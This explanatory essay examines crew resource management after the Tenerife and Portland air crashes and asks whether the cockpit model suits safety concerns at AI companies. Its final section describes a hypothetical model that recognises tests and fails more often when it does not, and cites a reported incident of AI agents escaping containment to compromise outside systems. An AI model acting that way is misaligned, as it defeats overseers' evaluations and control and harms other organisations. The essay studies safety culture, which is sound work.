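# Crew resource management after the Tenerife collision as a model for raising safety concerns in AI companies

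## The Tenerife collision and the question the captain dismissed

Crew resource management (CRM) trains flight crews to use all the people and information available to them, including the doubts of junior members, while the captain keeps command. Airlines adopted it in the years after 27 March 1977, when a KLM Boeing 747 taking off in fog at Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, Spain, struck a Pan American (Pan Am) 747 that was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other accident in aviation history. Seconds earlier, KLM's flight engineer had asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway, and his captain had told him that it was. Companies that build artificial intelligence also employ people who may notice a danger before their leaders do but lack the power to act on it, so CRM has some appeal as a model. How much these companies can learn from it depends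 partly on what happened at Tenerife, and short accounts of the collision contain some errors about that.

### Two aircraft on one runway

KLM flight 4805 from Amsterdam and Pan Am flight 1736 from Los Angeles and New York were both bound for Las Palmas, on the island of Gran Canaria. While they were in the air, a bomb went off in the Las Palmas terminal, and the airport closed because of the threat of a second one. Both flights were diverted to Los Rodeos, on neighbouring Tenerife, along with much of the other incoming traffic. According to *Accidente ocurrido el 27 de marzo de 1977*, the full report from Spain's air accident commission (CIAIAC), parked aircraft soon crowded the airport so badly that departing crews could not use the normal taxiway and had to taxi along the runway.

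When Las Palmas reopened, the Pan Am crew were ready to leave, but the KLM aircraft was blocking their way. Two of them measured the gap and found it too narrow, so they had to wait while KLM took on 55,500 litres of fuel. The flight to Las Palmas would take only about 25 minutes, but this load would also get the KLM captain home to Amsterdam. The investigators supposed that he wanted to avoid the queue for fuel at Las Palmas.

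The captain had reason to hurry. Until December 1976, a Dutch captain could extend his crew's working day at his own discretion. New rules removed that discretion and exposed him to fines, prison or the loss of his licence, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's lessons-learned page *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*. The new limit was too complicated to calculate in the cockpit, so he radioed Amsterdam, where the operations office told him there seemed to be no problem if he left before a certain hour. Meanwhile, the weather was getting worse. Los Rodeos is 632 metres above sea level, and what looks like fog there is often low cloud blowing across the field. Visibility on the runway fell from two or three kilometres at 16:50 to 300 metres at 17:02. The controllers could no longer see the runway, and they had no ground radar.

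A 747 of that period had a cockpit crew of three. The captain commanded the flight, the first officer (or copilot) shared the flying and, on this flight, also worked the radio, and the flight engineer monitored the engines and other systems. In *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated transcript for the television series NOVA, Krock names the KLM crew as captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, first officer Klaas Meurs and flight engineer Willem Schreuder. Veldhuyzen van Zanten was KLM's head of flight training and had passed Meurs as fit to fly the 747. Meurs had 9,200 flying hours, but only 95 on the 747. Schreuder had 17,031 flying hours, more than either pilot.

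A crew needed two separate permissions from the tower before leaving. The route clearance, which crews called the "ATC clearance" (for air traffic control), gave the heading and height to fly after take-off. The take-off clearance allowed the crew to start rolling. A crew with only a route clearance had to stay where it was.

### The last minute

The tower sent KLM to the far end of the runway to turn round, and told Pan Am to follow and leave by the third exit on the left. The Pan Am crew asked whether the controller had meant "first" or "third", and he clearly confirmed the third. But they went past it, perhaps by mistake or because the fourth was an easier turn for a 747. They were still looking for their exit when KLM lined up for departure.

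At 17:05:41 the KLM flight recorder registered a slight advance of the throttles. Within a third of a second Meurs said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain answered, "No, I know that. Go ahead, ask," and the aircraft stayed where it was.

Meurs then told the tower in one message that KLM was "ready for take-off" and "waiting for our ATC clearance". The controller gave only a route clearance in reply, but his wording included the phrase "right turn after take-off". The captain said "Yes" before the controller had finished. The captain released the brakes at 17:06:11, while Meurs was still reading the route back, and a second later he said, "Let's go ... check thrust."

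In the official transcript, Meurs ended his read-back with "We are now at take-off". The words are hard to make out, and he may have said "taking off", according to a case study of the accident by McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998) in *Human Factors*. The controller took this to mean that KLM was in position and waiting. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower tape together, hardly any of them realised that the aircraft was already moving.

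The controller replied, "Okay," and nearly two seconds later added, "Stand by for take-off, I will call you." During the pause, Pan Am's first officer began transmitting to make his plane's position clear: "and we are still taxiing down the runway". Simultaneous transmissions on one frequency interfere with each other, so the KLM crew heard a loud whistle over both sentences for about three seconds. The Spanish investigators judged that the whistle made the tower's words harder to hear, though they were still intelligible.

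The next exchange came through without interference. The controller asked Pan Am to report the runway clear, and Pan Am answered, "Okay, we'll report when we're clear." Less than two seconds after that reply, Schreuder asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain said, "What do you say?" Schreuder asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes." The men were speaking Dutch, and his word was *jawel*, a yes used to contradict a negative.

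Nobody in the cockpit raised the matter again. Just under eight seconds later, Meurs called V1, the speed beyond which a crew can no longer count on stopping on the remaining runway. The planes collided about 13 seconds after the captain's answer. All 248 people on the KLM aircraft died, as did 335 of the 396 on the Pan Am aircraft.

### The findings and the objections to them

*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), the official English text of the conclusions by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, attributed the "fundamental cause" to the KLM captain on four grounds. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not break off the take-off when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and answered the engineer's query with an emphatic yes.

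The investigators then asked how so able a pilot could have done this despite repeated warnings. They pointed to the shifting cloud, the overlapping transmissions and his worry about duty hours, and listed the loose radio language, the crowded airport and Pan Am's missed exit as further factors. The full report also suggests that his more than ten years as an instructor may have contributed. In simulator sessions the instructor usually plays the controller and issues the clearances himself, or the crew skip the radio altogether, so he had spent much of his working life in a setting where pilots took off without asking anyone outside the room.

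Their three recommendations were to comply exactly with clearances, use standard, unambiguous language, and keep the word "take-off" out of route clearances. None concerns how crew members talk to one another.

The Dutch objected at once. TIME's *A chilling plane crash report* records that their aviation service called the findings "very one-sided", and the Netherlands Aviation Safety Board (1979) published its own final report and comments. The Dutch side accepted that the captain had taken off too early but blamed a mutual misunderstanding. A route clearance that mentions take-off can be mistaken for permission to go when the aircraft is already lined up on the runway, and the Dutch argued that Pan Am's crew must have noticed the ambiguity, or they would not have interrupted. The Aviation Safety Network's database gives a probable cause much closer to this view than to the Spanish one,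 stating that the KLM aircraft took off "in the absolute conviction that this clearance had been obtained". KLM eventually accepted responsibility and compensated the victims' families.

The US Air Line Pilots Association's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1977) gives a third interpretation, with more weight on workload and wording. (The catalogue date must be too early, since the text comments on the Spanish report of October 1978.) Both KLM pilots were busy as the visibility dropped, while the engineer had finished his checks and had attention to spare. The controller had been addressing Pan Am as "Clipper" but switched to "Papa Alpha" when he asked it to report the runway clear. The association's study group concluded that the KLM crew did not realise whom he was talking to.

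Accounts differ on what Schreuder heard and understood. The Spanish investigators held that both messages were audible in the KLM cockpit and that Pan Am's reply prompted his question. McCreary and colleagues think that he, and apparently he alone, heard both. According to the pilots' association, he was the only one of the three to react to the tower's request, but the crew had not understood that it was meant for Pan Am. If Schreuder had followed the whole exchange, he had something close to proof that the runway was occupied, and a question was a weak way to say so. If he was unsure whom the tower had addressed, and had little more than "we'll report when we're clear" to go on, his evidence justified little more than a question. The captain may have registered neither message and simply told Schreuder what he already believed. The recorder preserved the sounds that reached the cockpit,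 but nobody can tell from them what each man took in.

### Did the juniors stay silent?

Two terms from the study of such accidents apply here. Safety voice means telling people with the power to act about a perceived danger. Meurs did this when the throttles moved, and Schreuder did it during the take-off run. The authority gradient is the difference in rank and standing between a leader and a junior, and the steeper it is, the harder it is for the junior to challenge the leader. It was steep between Veldhuyzen van Zanten and Meurs because the captain had also recently been Meurs's examiner. Schreuder had far more flying hours than the captain, but the captain had the higher rank and the greater reputation.

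Both the copilot, Meurs, and the flight engineer spoke up at Tenerife, and the captain heeded one of them but not the other. The usual summary is that they kept quiet. McCreary and colleagues go nearly that far, writing that neither man "so much as even challenged" the captain's decision, although they print the engineer's two questions a few pages earlier. They also describe the flight as Meurs's first as a copilot, which is hard to reconcile with his 9,200 hours.

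The two challenges differed in ways that probably mattered. Meurs opened with "Wait a minute" and stated flatly what was missing. The aircraft was hardly moving, and the captain could fix the problem with a radio call. Schreuder asked a question that could be answered in one word, and did not say what he had heard or what he wanted done. The captain was by then some twenty seconds into the take-off, and agreeing would have meant braking a fully fuelled 747 and perhaps losing the rest of the day's flying. McCreary and colleagues, drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, attribute this kind of softened speech to the copilot, but in the last minute, at least, it was the engineer who phrased his concern as a question.

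Meurs's objection also had a weakness. He had said that they lacked the ATC clearance, and once the route clearance came through, they had what he had asked for. No one in the KLM cockpit said during that minute that they still lacked a take-off clearance.

The FAA considers the captain's decision to take off the most important of the many errors people made, but it also faults the engineer, whose "lack of insistence" in its view let the take-off continue. That criticism seems hard on him. He asked twice, and the second time he named the aircraft. The captain heard the question clearly enough to answer it, but he didn't check first, though he could have radioed the tower or Pan Am, which was on the same frequency. A more insistent engineer might have stopped the take-off, but so might a captain who took the question as a reason to check.

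Most retellings overstate how certain it is that rank explains any of this. The Spanish investigators wrote that they could deduce nothing abnormal about authority in the cockpit from the recording. They based their case for deference on who the men were, reasoning that a copilot new to the 747, sitting beside one of the company's most prestigious captains, might prefer not to ask when in doubt. They wrote that the two juniors made no further objection "perhaps" because of the captain's prestige. Although the evidence had not changed, the FAA's page says that the investigators "believed" this, and McCreary and colleagues write that the two men "undoubtedly" behaved as they did because of the captain's credibility and a wish to keep the group together. The speaker in *Learning from the Tenerife Disaster*, a teaching video from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, goes further and describes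 the first officer's thoughts, saying that he knew the captain was leaving without permission and, having corrected him once, did not care to do so again.

That may be right, but none of the three men survived to be asked, and other explanations fit the same tape. Schreuder may have believed the captain, who sounded sure and might have heard something he had not. Meurs was busy with the read-back and then the take-off. If the Dutch are right that the crew honestly thought they had been cleared to go, and if that includes Meurs, then he stayed silent after the brakes came off because he shared the captain's mistake, not because the captain's rank kept him from voicing a doubt. The engineer's case better supports a lesson about hierarchy because his doubt is on the record. He was right to doubt, and the captain, the one person who could have stopped the aircraft, heard him with some seconds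 left to try.

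## Crew resource management: what pilots are taught and whether it works

The Tenerife collision was one of several accidents that led to CRM training. Short histories often present CRM as the airlines' response to Tenerife, but specialists do not always give the collision a prominent role. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces the American courses to a 1979 NASA workshop and a 1978 crash at Portland, Oregon, and does not mention Tenerife.

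### United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978 a United DC-8 with 189 people aboard was nearing Portland when its crew lowered the landing gear. They felt a heavy thump and got a green light for the nose wheel but no others, so the captain delayed landing to work on the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, describes the next hour in detail in *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979).

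The crew circled for 23 minutes and ran through every check they had. The captain then told United's maintenance centre that he had about 7,000 pounds of fuel and would hold for another 15 or 20 minutes while the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. He gave the attendants no time limit.

Shortly before 17:49 the first officer asked how much fuel they had, and the flight engineer told him 5,000 pounds. The first officer then asked the captain, who gave the same figure. The captain asked for landing calculations that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air. The engineer answered, "Not enough," and said fifteen minutes would run them really low. The captain still had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds. The fuel was soon down to 3,000 pounds, and the captain sent the engineer to check on the cabin. The engineer came back and reported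 "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain said "Okay" and turned to what they should do if the landing gear folded on touchdown.

When the first officer warned that they were losing an engine, the captain had to ask "Why?" twice before he got the answer, "Fuel." The aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb at about 18:15, some six nautical miles from the airport. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer died.

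The crew mentioned fuel often before the crash, although the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a page on its lessons, says that, with one exception, they said little about the fuel on board and how much they needed for the approach. They mostly mentioned fuel as a quantity. Only the engineer's "Not enough" related the quantity to the captain's plan, and nobody told the captain that they had to land at once.

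The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel state and to respond properly to it and to his crew's advisories. It listed as a contributing factor that the other two crew members had failed "either to fully comprehend the criticality of the fuel state" or to get their concern across to him. Helmreich and his co-authors shorten this to a lack of assertiveness by the flight engineer, which leaves out the possibility that the junior crew members had not grasped the danger. The American finding still dealt with communication in the cockpit, which the Spanish recommendations after Tenerife had left out.

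### From "charm school" to the simulator

In 1979, NASA researchers presented their findings on the causes of airline accidents at an industry workshop called Resource Management on the Flightdeck. They argued that most of the human errors behind crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The workshop gave the training its first name, cockpit resource management. KLM had begun its own human factors training in the late 1970s. That course drew on work the researcher Elwin Edwards had published in 1972, so at least the ideas behind it were older than the collision.

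United started the first comprehensive American course in 1981. Consultants from corporate management training modelled it on the "Managerial Grid", a seminar in which managers diagnose their own style. Early courses relied heavily on psychological tests and on games unrelated to flying, such as "Lost on the Moon", in which pilots ranked supplies by their value for survival. The courses urged juniors to be more assertive and captains less authoritarian, but did not define what either should do in a cockpit. Some pilots called it "charm school" or thought it was an attempt to manipulate their personalities. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight-crew human factors handbook* (2023) says that pilots saw the material on personality types as an attack on themselves or their colleagues, "with some justification", and that the courses left them to work out how to use any of it on the job.

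Later courses dealt more directly with the crew's work. By a second NASA workshop in 1986, the name was changing from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management, and airlines such as Delta were teaching briefings, stress management and ways to break a chain of errors. In the early 1990s the training spread to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics. Some airlines also had crews fly whole simulated trips, where they could practise together without risking their licences.

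The FAA combined these elements in 1990 in its Advanced Qualification Program. Airlines join voluntarily and get more freedom to design their own training. In exchange, they must give every flight crew CRM training and full simulated flights, build CRM into technical training, and formally evaluate how crews perform. Some airlines have gone further and added specific CRM behaviours to their checklists.

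By the late 1990s Helmreich and colleagues thought that much of this had lost its purpose. When asked what CRM was, pilots typically said it was training to make them work together better, without mentioning that the aim was to reduce error. The researchers wanted courses to start from the premise that everyone makes mistakes, and airlines to stop punishing honest mistakes while still refusing to accept deliberate rule-breaking. This approach, called just culture, also protects people who make honest reports, but it doesn't protect reckless conduct. American Airlines ran a confidential reporting scheme along these lines and received nearly 6,000 reports in two years.

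### What a crew learns to do

Suppose a pilot types the wrong waypoint into the flight computer, and the aircraft turns towards a mountain. Helmreich and his co-authors use this example to show how the parts of CRM work together. A careful briefing on the approach and its pitfalls may prevent the mistake. If it does not, the second pilot can catch the error by checking the entry before the computer acts on it. If both pilots miss it, a crew that keeps asking where the aircraft is may still notice the error in time.

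During a briefing, the captain can also ask the crew in advance to challenge him. He can say what would make him abandon a take-off and tell the others to speak up if they see it. A crew member who later objects is then doing what the captain asked, which is easier than contradicting him.

Graded assertion is a sequence of steps that junior crew members are taught to follow when something looks wrong. They first ask a question, then state a concern, then make a demand, and finally act. At Tenerife, the flight engineer, Schreuder, asked twice whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear, but he did not go beyond the first step. The table gives invented examples of what he might have said at each step.

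| Step | What Schreuder might have said | What the captain would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Did Pan Am say they're still on the runway?" | Answer, perhaps with a single word |
| Stated concern | "I'm worried. They said they'd report when clear, and I haven't heard them report." | Deal with the evidence |
| Demand | "Stop the take-off and check with the tower." | Stop, or openly refuse |
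| Action | "Stop!", as he or the copilot closes the throttles | Nothing, since the crew no longer waits for his agreement |

The second step would have helped most if Schreuder was unsure what he had heard. He could have said why he doubted that the runway was clear without claiming that it was occupied, and the captain would then have known that his engineer had heard something the captain might have missed.

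But Schreuder had less than eight seconds between the captain's answer and V1, too little time to go through four steps and wait for an answer at each. A junior with so little time has to start with one of the last steps. The sequence suits an emergency like Portland's much better, because the engineer there had around twenty minutes after saying "Not enough" to move on to "We have to turn for the airport now."

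The captain also has a duty to treat a challenge as a reason to check. At Tenerife, the captain would have had to say how he knew the runway was clear or, if he could not, stop and ask the tower.

The captain keeps their authority under crew resource management. In *Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, the chief pilot of the charter carrier Avion Express describes the captain as legally accountable for decisions that the whole crew helps to make. For instance, the cabin crew may know better than the pilots whether to divert for a sick passenger. The training tries to make the authority gradient shallower, but a crew still needs someone to settle disagreements.

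The last step of graded assertion, taking control, is the hardest to reconcile with the captain's command. It comes close to stop authority, the recognised power to halt an operation without the leader's agreement. It can also go wrong. Becker (2024), in *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, a doctoral thesis at City, University of London, identified 22 accidents and incidents in which the two pilots worked their controls against each other. His surveys suggest that pilots are generally reluctant to take control from a colleague.

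### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

Helmreich and colleagues explain why nobody can test whether CRM-trained crews crash less. Airliners crash so rarely, and courses differ so much, that no finite period will yield enough accidents to separate the effect of the training from other factors. Incident reports are more common, but pilots file them voluntarily, so a rise may reflect more incidents or a greater willingness to report them. More than twenty years later, the CAA still wrote that CRM's effect on accidents "is not known exactly".

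Researchers therefore measure behaviour and attitudes that should lead to safer flights. They observe behaviour in line audits, in which an observer joins an ordinary flight and the crew's licences are not at stake. Helmreich and his co-authors prefer these audits to simulator checks, because a crew can cooperate well for an examiner and stop doing so afterwards. The audits showed that training changed behaviour as intended when it included simulated flights and regular refreshers. Surveys at several organisations also found that attitudes improved, and most pilots rated their courses as effective and important.

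This is moderately good evidence that CRM changes what crews think and do, but weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. The team designed several of the measures itself and reports the direction of the changes more than their size.

It also reported failures. Every airline had a few pilots who rejected CRM outright, and their colleagues knew who they were. Remedial training did little for them, which is a problem because overbearing captains are the people the training most needs to reach. Among the majority who accepted CRM, support for it weakened within a few years, even with refresher courses. The researchers could only guess at the reasons. They suggested weak support from management and from the senior pilots who assess others, and courses that had become too general as they took in more kinds of staff.

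### Speaking up and being heard

Cockpit recordings show more directly what crews do in danger. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded 14,128 turns of conversation from 172 accidents. Someone in the crew voiced a concern in all but two of them. Earlier research, much of it based on surveys, interviews and simulations, had suggested that people raise only about 44% of their concerns. Tenerife and Portland, where the juniors spoke up and the captain carried on, therefore look typical. Noort and colleagues conclude that training should put more emphasis on "safety listening", meaning how people respond when someone warns of a danger.

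However, the study includes only accidents. It would leave out a flight on which the copilot spoke up and the captain turned back, so it cannot show how often speaking up works. Crews that did voice a concern may also not have done so early or clearly enough.

Noort and colleagues also looked for signs that CRM had made a difference. They found that speaking up and listening both changed over the decades, but only in cultures with low power distance, where people are less ready to accept inequality of rank as legitimate. They interpreted this as partial success for the training, but much else in aviation changed over the same years, so the trend may have other causes.

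Captains and copilots usually take turns flying while the other monitors, so if it makes no difference who is flying, accidents should divide about evenly between them. Becker went through reports of accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020 and could establish who was flying in 841. The captain was flying in 71% of them, and in 80% of those that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair. The captain's share rose over the period. An NTSB study of major American accidents between 1978 and 1990, which Becker cites, found that the captain was flying in 30 out of 37, or 81%.

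One explanation is that copilots correct captains less readily than captains correct copilots. Behrend and Dehais found support for this in a simulator experiment with 62 pilots, which Becker reviews. When the pilots were monitoring an approach that they should have abandoned, captains were more likely than copilots to break it off, but rank made no significant difference when they were flying it themselves. Workload and experience may also matter, because a captain who is flying has less attention for the wider situation, and the copilot monitoring the flight is usually less experienced.

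Becker tested his assumption that captains and copilots take turns flying by looking at collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should not depend on who is flying. The split was almost even, with 14 under captains and 16 under copilots, but the sample is small and would not reveal whether captains keep the harder landings for themselves. He could identify the flying pilot in only 37% of the events he selected. He judged that poor teamwork had contributed to 730 of the 834 events he could assess, but some of those judgments rest on his own reading of the reports, and a second expert checked only 32 events. The thesis does not compare these airlines with airlines that lack CRM training, so it cannot show that CRM has failed. It does suggest that decades of training have not made the captain's errors as easy to catch as the copilot's.

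*The Persistence of Safety Silence* (Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) also reports that most of the pilots surveyed had, as first officers, hesitated to share safety information or been silenced after sharing it. Two-thirds of the 822 respondents said they had hesitated between one and ten times a year. The study attributes this to a lack of psychological safety, the shared belief that one can raise a concern or admit a mistake without being punished or humiliated. Pilots who hesitated may still have spoken up, and the findings rely on pilots' recollections of their own behaviour.

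Perkins then tried to improve matters at a large US airline with 100 minutes of lectures and group discussion over two days. The abstract of her University of Washington dissertation, *Optimizing Risk Mitigation with Advanced Interpersonal Skills Training* (2024), refers to data from 1,600 pilots, which is roughly the number of instructors, examiners and managers who attended. She received 844 survey replies before the training, 1,164 straight after it and 250 six to nine months later.

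She asked the pilots to rate the importance of various skills to safety from one to five. The average rating for psychological safety rose from 3.14 to 4.10 among white men, who made up most of the group, and from 3.29 to 4.16 among the other pilots. Endorsement of the skills had fallen back by the third survey, much as Helmreich and his co-authors had found with earlier courses. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it measured what pilots thought of the training, so it cannot show whether anyone spoke up more in flight. Some of the old hostility also remained. About a tenth of the 304 written comments on the concepts were negative, and some respondents dismissed the ideas as "woke" or "touchy-feely".

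Her interviews, about a dozen in all, reveal more about how first officers come to stay silent. They described captains who micromanaged them or made decisions without consulting them. The first officers responded by running the checklists and otherwise saying nothing. One recalled seeing, as a new recruit, that the captain was about to fly through his assigned altitude, and being angry enough to think, "I'm just going to let him do it."

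### Other countries and other professions

The first American courses worked less well at other airlines. Helmreich and colleagues found that even within the United States, a course bought from another airline had less effect than one written for the company's own pilots. The results were much worse abroad. In countries where juniors regard questioning a superior as disrespectful, telling a copilot to be more assertive could achieve very little. A later paper, *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, criticises programmes "applied mindlessly" to non-Western pilots and to groups such as flight attendants. Some airlines adapted their training. Malaysian Airlines, for example, made national culture part of its course.

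Culturally mixed crews complicate this further. Pierobon describes the Air India Express crash of 22 May 2010, which killed 158 of the 166 people on board. The Indian first officer had tried to get his British captain to abandon an unstable approach. The official investigators blamed a steep authority gradient between an authoritative captain and a first officer who wanted to avoid conflict. One of the instructors Pierobon interviewed recommends training pilots in specific, observable behaviours, which an examiner can assess whatever the pilot's background. Air New Zealand's human factors training manager says that few events there have a multicultural element, and that most of those had other significant causes. These trainers are experienced, but the article offers no measurements to test their views.

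Becker's figures suggest that deference is a problem at Western airlines too. The captain was flying in 67% of the events at European airlines and 66% at North American ones, compared with 76% at Asian and Middle Eastern ones.

Medicine has had similar accidents and has also borrowed from CRM. Noort and colleagues cite the death of Elaine Bromiley, a British patient whose medical team dismissed concerns about her difficult airway. Hospitals have since adopted teamwork training based on CRM, along with aviation's non-punitive error reporting. According to an essay on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, such borrowing is partly due to pressure for quick solutions and superficial similarities between the two fields, and in most cases the methods have raised questions about "whether and how they improve patient safety".

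## The case for applying the cockpit model to AI companies, and its limits

Hospitals adopted CRM and kept the name. People who write about AI companies have also taken ideas from aviation, but few mention CRM or Tenerife. Most draw on the wider literature about safety culture, the priority an organisation gives to safety in practice.

### Who makes the comparison

The most direct borrowing of CRM comes from computer security. *Crew Resource Management for Security Teams* (Caudill, 2021) explores how CRM could help the people who protect a company's systems. The University of Melbourne's *CRMSON AI-powered Crew Resource Management Safety Optimiser Nexus* project studies whether AI can help flight crews work together, rather than whether CRM can help AI companies.

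Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) address rank more directly in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters. They write that a good safety culture gives a junior pilot permission to overrule a more senior colleague to prevent an accident. But they add that the junior's decision will stand only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe. For example, an airline that backs a copilot for breaking off a landing has accepted the delay and the cost of the extra fuel.

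Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that AI developers build a "speak-up culture", in which employees can raise concerns without fear, and say that aviation often calls this a just culture. The two ideas overlap, but the protection that the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes is for people who report their own mistakes. A pilot who reports flying through his assigned altitude is admitting a mistake, whereas a researcher who objects to the release of an AI model is usually criticising a more senior person's decision. The researcher needs protection from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm for raising a concern. Just culture in the stricter sense would help an engineer who wants to report that she set up a safety test wrongly.

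Outside assessors have begun to grade AI companies on their speak-up culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% because its policy on raising concerns guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, also pointed to aviation in a 2026 essay in The Atlantic. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his argument that AI laboratories should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員* (AFPBB News, 2026) reports that he blamed a run of recent incidents on a way of working that puts speed and flexibility first. The news reports of his essay cover backups and procedures, but not how juniors challenge their seniors.

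### The argument, premise by premise

The case for bringing CRM into AI companies depends on four claims: staff notice dangers before their leaders do, rank and deadlines keep them from saying so clearly or at all, training and the conduct of leaders can change this, and earlier warnings lead to better decisions.

Campos and colleagues write that people several levels below senior management create and observe much of the risk, and that AI developers may discover new dangers by chance. This is plausible, since whoever reads the test transcripts will usually be the first to see a model behave oddly, but they describe it without measuring it. Leaders also know things that their staff do not, such as other teams' test results, which may answer a junior employee's concern.

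The evidence that rank suppresses warnings comes from workplaces outside AI development. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) cites a survey of 363 medical employees in which senior staff were more likely to speak up than junior staff. *Safety First* (2026), a study of how employees adopt AI tools, cites earlier research for the claim that junior staff are typically more sensitive to interpersonal risk.

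A friendly boss may not be enough to remove an authority gradient. Psych Safety's *The Tenerife Disaster* notes that the KLM captain asked people to call him "Jaap" and believed in partnership, and argues that authority gradients form between positions, whatever the personalities. It also separates four kinds of power (formal, informal, demographic and expert), all of which favoured the captain. In an AI company, they may not all favour the same person. A junior researcher can know far more about a test than the executive who will act on it, which ought to make the gradient less steep. Deadlines and incentives could still stop her doubts from reaching the executive. Campos and colleagues warn that when each level of management has reasons to pass on good news, senior leaders may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know.

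CRM training has improved pilots' attitudes and observed behaviour, although the effects fade. Kroll and colleagues accept that team training can substantially improve safety when it helps people overcome hierarchy, but they also cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. Leaders' actions after the course probably matter more than the course itself. The National Academies reproduce a list of ten traits of a good safety culture, which includes telling employees what the organisation did about their concerns. An AI company could start doing that without any training.

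An AI company could also ask its staff whether they feel able to speak up. The FAA's aviation safety office did so in 2023, in an anonymous survey based on the ten traits. Officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up but that leaders needed to explain their decisions better. But only 37% replied, and people who distrust their employer may be less likely to answer its surveys.

The claim that earlier warnings improve decisions has the least support. The accidents that Noort and colleagues studied show that a warning alone is not enough. The person who hears it must also be able to check it and be willing to accept the consequences of acting on it, and both are harder in a company than in a cockpit.

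### A researcher doubts a safety test

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in ten days. The company has tested it on 400 simulated office tasks to see how often it does something its instructions forbid. The model did so in four runs, or 1%, which is below the company's limit of 2%, so it passed. A researcher then reads the transcripts and notices that in 240 runs the model remarked that the task looked like a test. All four failures came from the other 160 runs, where the failure rate was 2.5%. Robinson raised this kind of problem in his essay, warning that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once people are using them, according to AFPBB News.

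The researcher begins by asking her manager, "Did anyone check whether the model recognised the test?" He says all recent models do that now and then. She then states her concern, "When it didn't mention a test, it failed 2.5% of the time, and our limit is 2%." He replies that four failures are too few to tell. He has a point, because four failures in 160 runs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 6%. So she makes a demand, "Postpone the release until we've rerun this in a form the model doesn't recognise."

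Up to this point graded assertion works quite well, and she has far more time for each step than Schreuder had. But a captain who hears "Stop the take-off" must either stop or visibly carry on. Her manager can forward the demand to a committee, offer to monitor the model after its release, or put the matter on next week's agenda, and the release date then arrives without anyone having refused her.

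The final step, action, has no counterpart at an AI company. A copilot's training allows him to take the controls as a last resort, but if the researcher deleted the release files, the company would rightly call it sabotage. She can go to the board, a regulator or a journalist, or she can resign, but somebody else has to stop the release.

A company that wanted this step would have to create it, for instance by letting a named safety reviewer hold any release for five working days while a second team repeats the disputed test. The time limit would make this stop authority easier for managers to accept.

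### How a company differs from a cockpit

Durney argues in *Patients Aren't Planes* that health care can learn from aviation but will not become safer by simply copying its practices. AI companies resemble cockpits even less than operating theatres do.

Schreuder had only seconds, while the researcher has ten days. The extra time should help her, because she can collect and record evidence, but it also gives her opponents time to wear her down, especially if she has to reargue the whole case at every meeting. Some AI dangers develop much faster. Campos and colleagues point out that a model can become dangerous during training, well before release. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and compromised another organisation's live systems.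 An employee who sees that happening needs permission to cut the connection first and explain later, which is close to what a cockpit crew learns.

The difference in evidence weakens the cockpit model more than the difference in time does. A runway is either clear or occupied, and the KLM captain could have found out by radio within seconds. A captain's duty to check before dismissing a challenge is reasonable largely because checking is so quick and easy. Nobody can look up whether a model will do harm after its release. Two competent people can read the same transcripts and disagree, as the researcher and her manager did, and specialists do not even agree on which dangers count. Barkett and colleagues worry about failures too large to recover from, while Kroll and colleagues reject discussion of risks from hypothetical future inventions as a distraction from present systems. A new test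 may also take weeks. If every doubt set off new tests, managers might stop taking doubts seriously, a danger that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls alarm fatigue.

Companies can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what result would stop them. Campos and colleagues propose pairs of thresholds. When a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, development goes on hold. A captain's briefing before take-off can likewise set out what would make the crew stop. But a company that sets its own thresholds can also change how it measures its results against them. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank, which showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. The bank's risk staff responded by changing core assumptions in the model used for the test, and about two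 and a half years later the bank collapsed. In the researcher's case, someone might similarly propose counting only the average over all 400 runs.

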